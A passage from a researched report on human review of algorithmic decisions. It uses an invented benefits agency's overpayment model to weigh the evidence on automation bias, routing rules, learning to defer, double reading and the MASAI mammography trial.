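Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images and classify pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments did not establish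 this explanation, but it fits the DocBot arithmetic.

For an organisation choosing between review and full automation, the split is more useful than the average. If the AI alone does better than the human alone, the result of −0.54 suggests that reviewers may make things worse. But most of these experiments measured performance on a task without giving more weight to the more harmful error, and as the agency's figures show, a less accurate process can do less harm. Gaube and colleagues also treat a human and AI together outperforming either alone as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Less demanding forms are detecting the system's errors and taking over when it fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A reviewer who mostly leaves the system alone and takes over when it breaks down could be well worth having, and an experiment that scores people on ordinary cases would hardly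 show that benefit.

The 2024 result is also less settled than its fame suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from their earlier synthesis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of the task. This suggests giving the caseworker a question of her own, such as whether the income was a single payment, instead of having her repeat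 the model's whole assessment. However, the finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

A weakness of *AutoAnalysis* is that AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another developer's model, agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions made after a full reading. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so it offers only indirect evidence about software that scores benefit claims.

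Medical syntheses report similar results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, concludes that AI can improve clinicians' work but that the combination rarely achieves full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. This is encouraging for decision support, but it is a poor reason to appoint junior clinicians as reviewers. Their gains may have come mostly from the AI correcting them, and a reviewer's job is to correct the AI.

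The agency can find out which case applies to it by testing its caseworkers and the model on the same sample of old claims, which investigators have already settled. If the caseworkers decide these claims without seeing the model's score, the agency will learn whether they or the model are more accurate alone, and how often the caseworkers are right when the model is wrong. The sample should exclude claims used to train the model, because they would make it look more accurate than it is.

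### Green's case against oversight mandates

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that a law requiring human review may itself do harm if reviewers often fail to catch errors. Green surveyed 41 policies and found two faults. The policies ask people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do, such as reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong. They also make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because a person appears to be in charge. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility when the algorithm does harm.

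The second fault is harder to demonstrate, although In-Mind reports strong evidence for part of it. In a growing number of studies, people felt more comfortable with AI in high-risk uses if a human was involved, and In-Mind warns that a person's mere presence can raise trust without improving anything. These studies measured attitudes, so they don't show that governments bought worse systems because a law promised a reviewer, although the promise has probably helped to win an argument at times.

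Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main control on government algorithms. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve these justifications democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The benefits agency, for example, would have to publish its estimated catch rate and explain why it wants to predict overpayments.

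An agency could easily submit an organisation chart and a training certificate as evidence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that regulators can observe whether someone was assigned and trained, but that this is a poor proxy for whether that person can really override the system. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and the paper is a preprint, but the point doesn't depend on his legal model, since even the random team of caseworkers could have excellent certificates.

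One objection to Green is that an agency can't show that review works before trying it. The test on settled claims largely answers this, but caseworkers who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than they will after a year of routine flags. Approval should therefore expire unless the agency can show that review works on real cases.

Another objection is that Green holds algorithms to a test that has never been applied to purely human decision-making. If investigators wrongly suspend even more people without a model than with one, delaying the model also does harm. This is a good reason to measure the existing process too, and the settled claims may allow that. The objection doesn't help an agency that has no figures for either the model or the existing process.

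A third reply is that an imperfect safeguard is better than none, but this is true only if the reviewers prevent more harm than they cause. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack time and knowledge, but still prefer having the extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. In the calculation, at a catch rate of 10%, the agency would pay £12,000 a month for a safeguard that leaves it with more errors, and people might trust the system more because the safeguard exists.

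### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Another reply is that people are owed a human decision even if review does not improve accuracy. Corrêa and colleagues, who are legal scholars, discuss two reasons for this view, accountability and empathy. There is also a more far-reaching version of this reply, based on dignity.

Accountability is a reason to make a person responsible for a system's decisions, since a machine can't be punished, pay compensation or answer for what it did. That person need not be the reviewer. An agency can compensate a claimant whether or not a caseworker read the file, and the manager who set the threshold for flagging cases is more responsible than the employee who received 600 flags. If a caseworker could not have known that a suspension was wrong, making her sign for it gives the agency someone to blame without making anyone more accountable. Accountability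 justifies review only when the reviewer has the evidence and the power to change the outcome, and even then the managers should remain answerable for the system.

Empathy is the basis of the argument for discretion. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who speaks to a failing student and learns that he has an undiagnosed illness or looks after his siblings. She can then extend his deadlines or arrange tutoring. Talking to him lets her respond better to his marks, even though the marks may have been correct.

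The net-benefit formula can count justified leniency as an error. Suppose the model correctly flags an overpayment, but suspending the claim would make a mother lose her home. A caseworker who keeps the payments going and recovers the money in instalments has done well, yet the agency would record a false override. The agency can avoid this by counting the model's output as right only if suspension was the right action, not merely if the claim was overpaid. Discretion can also introduce bias if caseworkers are more lenient towards claimants who write well or resemble them. The argument for discretion therefore applies where the rules allow some latitude, the reviewer can learn about the person's circumstances, and someone checks who benefits from the leniency.

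The argument from dignity depends least on results. On this view, a person who is about to lose her income should be able to put her case to someone who can understand it and must give her reasons, even if the system's score is accurate. The argument is strong for decisions that express a judgement about someone, such as a criminal sentence, but weaker for medical scans, where most patients would presumably prefer the more accurate reading.

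A caseworker who approves a flag in silence gives the claimant no hearing and no reasons, so the argument from dignity can't justify the kind of review that many organisations provide. It supports a conversation with the claimant, which an agency could offer without letting the caseworker overturn every score on instinct. Where real review costs slightly more than it saves, dignity may be reason enough to have it. At the 10% catch rate, the loss of £2,400 comes to £4 for each flagged claim, and a legislature could reasonably decide that a hearing is worth that. The legislature should then say that it is paying for the hearing itself, not for protection against errors.

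### When review can't work

Adding reviewers won't help if the evidence doesn't exist, the time is too short, or the reviewers have less information than the model uses. Where the law requires human oversight, the organisation can't remove the reviewers either, so it has to change the system or how it is used. In-Mind similarly warns against expecting overseers to be the last line of defence against every remaining risk.

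The agency could narrow its use of the system by raising the threshold, which might leave 300 flags, of which only 60 are mistaken. It could instead keep all 600 flags but use them only to send a letter asking for a payslip, so that a claimant flagged by mistake would have to do some paperwork but would not lose her rent money.

An automatic fail-safe puts the system into a less harmful state without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. For the agency, this might be a rule that payments continue whenever the employer's record shows a one-off payment, or a daily limit on suspensions that stops the process if flags suddenly double. Such rules work at any hour and without lapses in attention, but they catch only the problems their designers foresaw. They also need a state that is safe for the people affected. For a claimant, that means continued payment, although an engineer might assume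 it means stopping everything.

A better model leaves fewer errors for reviewers to catch. Suppose that correcting how the model treats back wages eliminates 100 of the 240 mistaken flags and keeps all 360 correct ones. Reviewers may then catch a smaller share of the mistaken flags, because those that remain are likely to be ones they can't identify from a payslip.

The table compares these options with not using the model. It uses the same invented prices and leaves out delay and the cost of changing the model. Reviewers wrongly overturn 10% of correct flags throughout.

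| What the agency does | Mistaken flags | Correct flags | Monthly result against not using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspends every flagged claim | 240 | 360 | −£96,000 |
| Reviews flags, 10% catch rate | 240 | 360 | −£98,400 |
| Reviews flags, 50% catch rate | 240 | 360 | −£2,400 |
| Reviews flags, 60% catch rate | 240 | 360 | +£21,600 |
| Raises the threshold, no review | 60 | 240 | +£36,000 |
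| Raises the threshold, 50% catch rate | 60 | 240 | +£50,400 |
| Corrects back wages, no review | 140 | 360 | +£4,000 |
| Corrects back wages, 25% catch rate | 140 | 360 | +£14,600 |

With these figures, raising the threshold does more good than hiring reviewers who catch 60% of the original mistakes. Review still helps after either change, but the system would then do more good than harm even without it.

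The last option is not to deploy the system. An agency that has already paid for a model will find this hard, and it can easily avoid the decision by promising human review. Gaube and colleagues accept that in some settings effective oversight may not be humanly possible. If the agency can't narrow the use, build a fail-safe or improve the model enough, it should leave the flags switched off and let its investigators find overpayments as they did before.

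## Choosing which cases a person sees

The benefits agency screens 10,000 claims a month. At fifteen minutes per file, its caseworkers would need 2,500 hours to read them all, which is the work of more than sixteen full-time employees. The agency therefore needs a routing rule for which claims go to a caseworker and which the system handles alone.

### Five routing rules

| Rule | What the agency would send to a caseworker | What it misses |
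|---|---|---|
| Every adverse decision | All 600 flags | Overpayments that the model did not flag |
| Low model confidence | Claims that score close to the threshold | Mistakes with very high or very low scores |
| Listed triggers | Claims with a known difficulty, such as a one-off payment | Difficulties that nobody has listed |
| High stakes | Claims where a mistake would cost a great deal | Small mistakes repeated across many households |
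| Random sample | A fixed share of all claims | Most individual mistakes |

Reviewing every adverse decision makes sense where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment, but it isn't always clear which outputs are adverse. For example, if the model fails to flag an overpayment, the household benefits at first but owes a large debt when an auditor finds the error a year later.

A rule that sends high-stakes cases to a person works only if the agency knows the stakes before anyone opens the file. Its records show the size of the payment, but probably not that the claimant is behind on her rent. A list of triggers for review is easy to explain and test, and it lets the agency choose the reviewer as well as the case. Gaube and colleagues, for instance, suggest that a domain expert might review borderline cases while an operator monitors single outputs. But agencies often add a difficulty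 to the list only after the system has harmed someone.

A random sample is a poor way to catch errors, since an agency that samples 2% of its claims will find about 2% of the errors. But it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the errors are, so the agency can use it to check its other rules for choosing cases.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Sending uncertain cases to a person works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of claims scored 0.9 are overpaid. Engineers can check this on old claims, but the result holds only for new claims that resemble them.

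Suppose a simple model uses one number, the gap between the wage a claimant declared and the wage her employer reported. It multiplies the gap in pounds by 0.004, subtracts 2, and converts the result *s* to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A gap of £500 gives an *s* of 0 and a score of 0.5, the most uncertain score possible. A gap of £1,000, near the top of the range in the training data, gives a score of 0.88. If a claimant receives back wages that create a gap of £3,000, *s* is 10 and her score is 0.99995. The training data contained no claim like hers, so the score is this high only because the formula continues the trend beyond the data that supported it.

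Under a confidence rule, the agency would send the £500 gap to a caseworker and suspend the claim of the woman with back wages without anyone reading it. The sum does not measure how unusual a claim is. The agency can add a separate check that sends a claim to a person if any number falls outside its range in the training data. That check would catch the £3,000 gap but miss an odd combination of ordinary numbers, or a hardship that the row does not record.

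### Learning to defer

A confidence rule also ignores the reviewer. Some claims are hard for the model and just as hard for the caseworker, and sending her those wastes her time. Madras and colleagues (2018) proposed training a second rule, alongside the model, to predict where the person will do better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then worked out a sound way to train both together. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the method, which for the agency would go like this:

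1. Collect old claims for which the agency has both the true answer, *y*, and the answer a caseworker gave, *m*.
2. Set up a classifier, *h*, which predicts the answer from the claim's data, *x*, and a "rejector", *r*, which is 0 if the classifier should decide and 1 if the caseworker should.
3. Count the mistakes of whichever one decides. The loss for one claim is (1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y], where each square bracket is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
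4. Choose *h* and *r* to make the average loss as small as possible.

The best possible rejector sends a case to a caseworker when the caseworker's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer. If the model gives its top answer on a claim a 70% probability, and caseworkers get such claims right 90% of the time because the payslip settles them, the claim goes to a caseworker. If the model gives its top answer on another claim a 60% probability, and caseworkers get such claims right 55% of the time, the model decides the claim. A rule that sends every claim below 75% confidence to a person would send both.

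A training program can't easily minimise a count of mistakes, because the count changes in whole steps rather than smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as a third answer alongside "overpaid" and "not overpaid", and give each answer its own score. Training raises the score of the true answer on every old claim, and raises the score of "defer" only on claims that the caseworker got right. In use, the system defers whenever "defer" scores at least as high as every other answer.

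This basic version treats all mistakes as equally bad and ignores the reviewer's time. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a penalty for each deferral. In a test on synthetic data, the system passed every final decision to the person when the penalty was below 0.05. At 0.5, its accuracy fell to about 83%, the same as a model that never defers. The method is still weak on unfamiliar claims because the rejector, like the classifier, learns from old claims.

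The evidence on how learning to defer works with real reviewers is thin, because researchers usually simulate the person. Mou and colleagues designed a system for reviewers whose accuracy changes over the day. They cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their system takes account of whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right, and it outperformed ordinary learning to defer on three tasks. The reviewers were simulated, although for one task the simulation copied the accuracy curves of real image annotators. A benefits agency would also struggle to give such a system timely feedback, because it may take weeks to establish whether a caseworker was right.

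*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) comes a little closer to studying real people, because it uses labels that human annotators gave to photographs. It compares a learned rule with one that defers to a random available expert whenever confidence is below 0.5. The learned rule picked substantially more accurate experts, but the researchers had added noise so that each expert was good at different categories, which gave the rule a pattern to find.

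In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that standard methods may defer a disproportionate number of cases from rare classes, so a reviewer's queue can differ considerably from the full caseload. They then tested 226 people on cases that such a system would defer. Participants whose queue consisted mostly of one class were less accurate on that class than participants with a more balanced queue, whichever class it was. The study's classification task is very different from reviewing benefits claims, but the result suggests that a routing rule can make reviewers less accurate as well as determine which cases they see. The agency could test this by mixing some ordinary claims into the queue.

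### What the flags leave out

Caseworkers who see only flagged claims never find the overpayments that the model missed. Suppose the agency also gives them a random sample of 200 of the 9,400 unflagged claims, and they find four overpayments. That 2% rate implies that the model missed about 188 overpayments in the month. The model correctly flagged 360, so it found roughly two-thirds of the estimated 548 overpayments.

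The sample contained only four missed overpayments, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or roughly 50 to 470 missed overpayments. That is precise enough to distinguish a modest problem from a disastrous one, but not to show whether the model has improved since last month. Reading the sample also takes 50 hours at fifteen minutes a file. The agency could instead read 50 claims a month and pool four months of results, provided that neither the model nor the claimants change much over that time.

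Retraining can preserve the blind spot. If the agency retrains its model only on the claims caseworkers reviewed, the new model gets no examples of the overpayments the old one missed. A system that learns while in use which cases to send to a person has a similar problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers a setting in which human feedback arrives late and only for the cases the system sent.

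To find missed cases rather than just count them, an organisation can search where they are likely to be. Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet had an AI system re-examine the mammograms of 59,810 women whom screening had cleared. According to Alto Adige's *Tumore del seno, Ia scopre le donne ad alto rischio*, the system classed 4,555 of them, or 7.6%, as being at high risk of a missed cancer. Of these, 1,315 joined a randomised comparison of an additional MRI scan with ordinary screening. Over 27 months, the risk of a delayed diagnosis was 5 per 1,000 among women offered the scan and 26 per 1,000 among the others. A targeted search makes sense here because MRI finds more tumours than mammography but needs too many resources to offer to everyone, as Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. The search can't replace the random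 sample, because nobody examined the other 92% more closely.

### 150 hours of work and 100 hours of staff

Reviewing 600 flagged claims a month at fifteen minutes each takes 150 hours. If the agency has only 100 hours, 200 claims go unreviewed each month, and it must either leave those payments suspended or release them unchecked. To avoid this, it could hire someone for the other 50 hours, cut each review to ten minutes, or raise the threshold until the model flags about 400 claims.

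The table uses the invented prices and the 10% false override rate from the earlier calculation, but the £20 now pays for a fifteen-minute review. It assumes 120 of the 400 flags at the higher threshold are mistaken, and that a shorter review lowers the catch rate from 50% to 40%.

| Option | Hours | Flags reviewed | Catch rate | Monthly result against not using the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 150 | 600 | 50% | −£2,400 |
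| Ten-minute reviews | 100 | 600 | 40% | −£22,400 |
| Raise the threshold | 100 | 400 | 50% | +£32,800 |

Raising the threshold works best here because most of the 200 flags it removes are mistakes. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, since they include the model's high-confidence errors, but this option would still work better than hiring even if reviewers caught only 21% of them. However, it also leaves 80 more overpayments unflagged.

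Hiring more reviewers is better than leaving cases unread when a missed case does far more harm than a mistaken flag. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019) estimated what would happen if radiologists didn't read mammograms with low AI scores. One threshold would have cut their reading by 47% but missed 7% of the exams that showed cancer. A lower threshold would have cut their reading by 17% and missed 1% of those exams. Few hospitals would accept missing 7% to avoid recruiting another radiologist, though some can't find one to recruit.

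Cutting reviews to ten minutes lets a person review every flag without new staff. It saves £4,000 a month compared with hiring, but that saving disappears if caseworkers miss four more mistaken flags, a fall in the catch rate of less than two percentage points. The cut is sensible only if caseworkers now spend the last five minutes of each review on something other than checking, such as copying figures between screens.

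All three plans use all the available hours on flagged claims. If the agency raised the threshold a little further, so that it got 350 flags, reviewing them would take 87.5 hours and leave 12.5 hours to read 50 unflagged claims.

### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers tested a routing rule in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system determined how many radiologists would read each exam.

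*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the system gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were to look at only after reading the image without them. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled 38.9% of that group, so they did not simply follow the score.

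The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. They correspond to the agency's missed overpayments. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's latest publication, reports the rate.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
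|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The new procedure passed because the upper limit was below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose significantly. Some of that rise could reflect cancers that would never have caused harm.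 Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, but none of those of the most common in situ type were low-grade.

Routing alone may not explain the trial's good results, because the radiologists in the AI group also had the scores and the marks, and the trial did not test these separately. In the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain that they showed the scores because they expected radiologists to look harder at high-risk exams and to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

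MASAI also supports the benefits agency's arrangement less than it may seem to, because a person still read every exam and the score only determined whether a second person read it too. In the first 80,000 women, single readers found 36 of the 244 cancers in the AI group, and the agency's rule would have left cases like these unread. Most of the 36 had scores of 8 or 9. Only six were among the 30,464 exams that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000.

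In a later study, no one read the low-risk exams. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, according to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026). But recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had set as acceptable. The higher detection rate does not show how many cancers were among the unread exams. To find that out, someone has to wait for interval cancers or read a sample of those exams.

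### A second reader or a second signature

A second reviewer can help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether she examines the case herself. Suppose each caseworker catches 60% of mistaken flags and wrongly overturns 10% of correct ones, and two of them read all 600 files without seeing each other's decisions. If their errors are independent and the agency restores the payment when either objects, the pair will catch 84% of the mistakes, because the second caseworker catches 60% of the 40% that the first one missed. They will also wrongly overturn 19% of the correct flags. At the agency's prices, the second reading costs £12,000 a month and improves the result from £21,600 to £54,240.

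If the agency instead requires both to object, the pair catches only 36%, fewer than one caseworker alone, and wrongly overturns 1%. If a third, equally skilled caseworker settles disagreements, the group catches about 65% and wrongly overturns about 3%. How the agency resolves disagreements is therefore the most important part of a rule that adds a second reviewer.

Unlike an independent second reader, a countersigner opens a file that already contains a decision and adds her name. If she always agrees, the catch rate stays at 60% and the agency has spent up to £12,000 for nothing. Counting disagreements helps to tell the two arrangements apart. Two independent readers with these error rates would disagree on 180 of the 600 files, so a second reviewer who disagrees on three is almost certainly just signing. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches requires separate verification,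 which a countersignature would not provide.

Real readers fall somewhere between these extremes, and two people who look at the same image tend to miss the same faint tumours. An older meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, a useful but modest gain. MASAI can't show how much independence matters, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment in both groups. In Germany, where two radiologists must read each mammogram independently, screening still found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

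An AI system may miss different cancers from those a radiologist misses. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI did not reduce cancer detection beyond the accepted margin. It reports a similar result for AI alone. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a simulation of British screening, found that adding AI to two radiologists would produce the largest health gain but would not be worth the cost. Replacing one radiologist with AI would be cost-effective, and replacing both would be more so, though its authors warn that the gains may shrink in routine practice.

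At the benefits agency, two caseworkers who read the same file after seeing the model's flag are likely to make the same mistakes. The second caseworker should at least decide before she sees the first one's answer. She would add more if she also had different evidence, for example by phoning the employer while her colleague reads the payslip.

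## Setting up the review of single decisions

Once the benefits agency has chosen which files a caseworker reads, it must decide what evidence she sees, whether she judges the claim before seeing the model's output, what explanation comes with that output, how long she may take, and what happens to her if she overrules the model. These choices matter because a wrong output can mislead even experts.

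### How strongly a wrong output influences people

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

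| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The size of the effect may differ in hospitals, because the system was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a system with that error rate, although rarer mistakes could be even harder to notice.

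Experience protected people better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's marks. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable without its marks but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63.3% of scans either way. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the exact figures mean little. A plausible reason for the difference from mammography is that a false alarm marks one spot, which an expert can examine and dismiss, whereas a BI-RADS rating sums up the whole image. Earlier research summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) also suggests that automation bias grows as outputs become more complicated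 to verify.

Some of the automation bias found in experiments may come from participants who don't care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited them, while five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and often wanted to finish quickly. Indifference can't explain the mammography result, since those participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

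### What evidence to show

A caseworker catches some kinds of error much more easily than others, even when everything she needs is on the screen. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with an emissions figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the workers judged whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that didn't meet the task's definitions, although those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen.

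The agency should expect the same pattern. If the model uses an income of £3,000 and the payslip shows £300, most caseworkers will notice. Fewer will notice if the £3,000 is correct but consists of back wages, which the agency's rules do not treat as regular income. Printing the rule on the screen probably won't be enough, so the screen should include a direct question about whether the payment was a one-off.

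An output can also affect which evidence people look at. AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the images less. Similarly, showing a caseworker a payslip does little good if the output leads her to skip it.

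She also needs evidence that the model did not have. Without it, she may have little but her own preferences to weigh against the model's output. This happened in an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. One group chose without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants in the third group that relying on their model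 could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded an applicant two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. The recommendations still affected their choices. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. The fair model removed that bias but not the bias over nationality, while the discriminatory model turned choices against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because people overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. The professionals saw only six characteristics of each applicant, such as age, income and an interview score, and could not meet anyone. In interviews afterwards, they said their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation, which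 they could not do in the experiment.

### Whether to judge first

A common remedy for automation bias is to make the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the system's. This is meant to get her to investigate disagreements instead of starting from the system's output.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known support for this idea. In its experiment, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some displays gave a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others were "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think. One had participants answer first and then let them revise, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one showed it only if they clicked. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the immediate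 displays and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate displays and 27% with the forcing designs. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

A newer experiment with medical participants found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians (including 18 final-year medical students, whom they counted as physicians) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then reduced its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half classified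 each sound themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong by the last block, so participants' final answers matched the AI's on about 42% of those recordings. Judging a recording before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were correct 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

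| | Buçinca and colleagues | Schlicker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 199 online workers | 48 physicians and final-year students |
| Question | Which of about ten ingredients has the most carbohydrates? | Is this heart sound normal or abnormal? |
| AI's accuracy | 75% throughout | 90%, 60%, 50%, then 0% |
| How to check the AI | Look at the photograph | Replay the recording |
| Remedy tested | Three forcing designs, pooled | Judging first |
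| Result | Less over-reliance | No overall gain |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 2021 result combines three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so it is not specific evidence for judging first. Their participants also had much more room to improve. With the immediate displays, they did slightly worse than the 10% expected from guessing, perhaps because many copied the suggestion without studying the photograph. In the heart-sound experiment, even participants who saw the AI's answer first had to play the recording, so they had less need for a design that made them examine the evidence.

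The tasks also differ in how easily a person can settle a disagreement. Someone who looks again at a photograph of a meal may see the rice that the AI missed. A physician who replays a faint murmur hears the same ambiguous sound, and may decide that a system with 96% accuracy is more likely to be right. The confidence ratings fit this explanation. Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers over the session, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants came to doubt themselves rather than the AI. The last block is hard to interpret, however, because the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction.

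Two other medical studies show how people abandon a correct judgement. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's heat map and verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging chose the treatment plan that matched the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly. A caseworker could similarly record that a payment was back wages and still suspend the claim.

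Asking the reviewer to judge a case before she sees the model's output makes most sense where she can check the facts, as she can with a payslip. It also leaves a record of her first answer, the model's output and her final answer, so the agency can see how often she abandoned a correct judgement. But it takes time, and reviewers may dislike it. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

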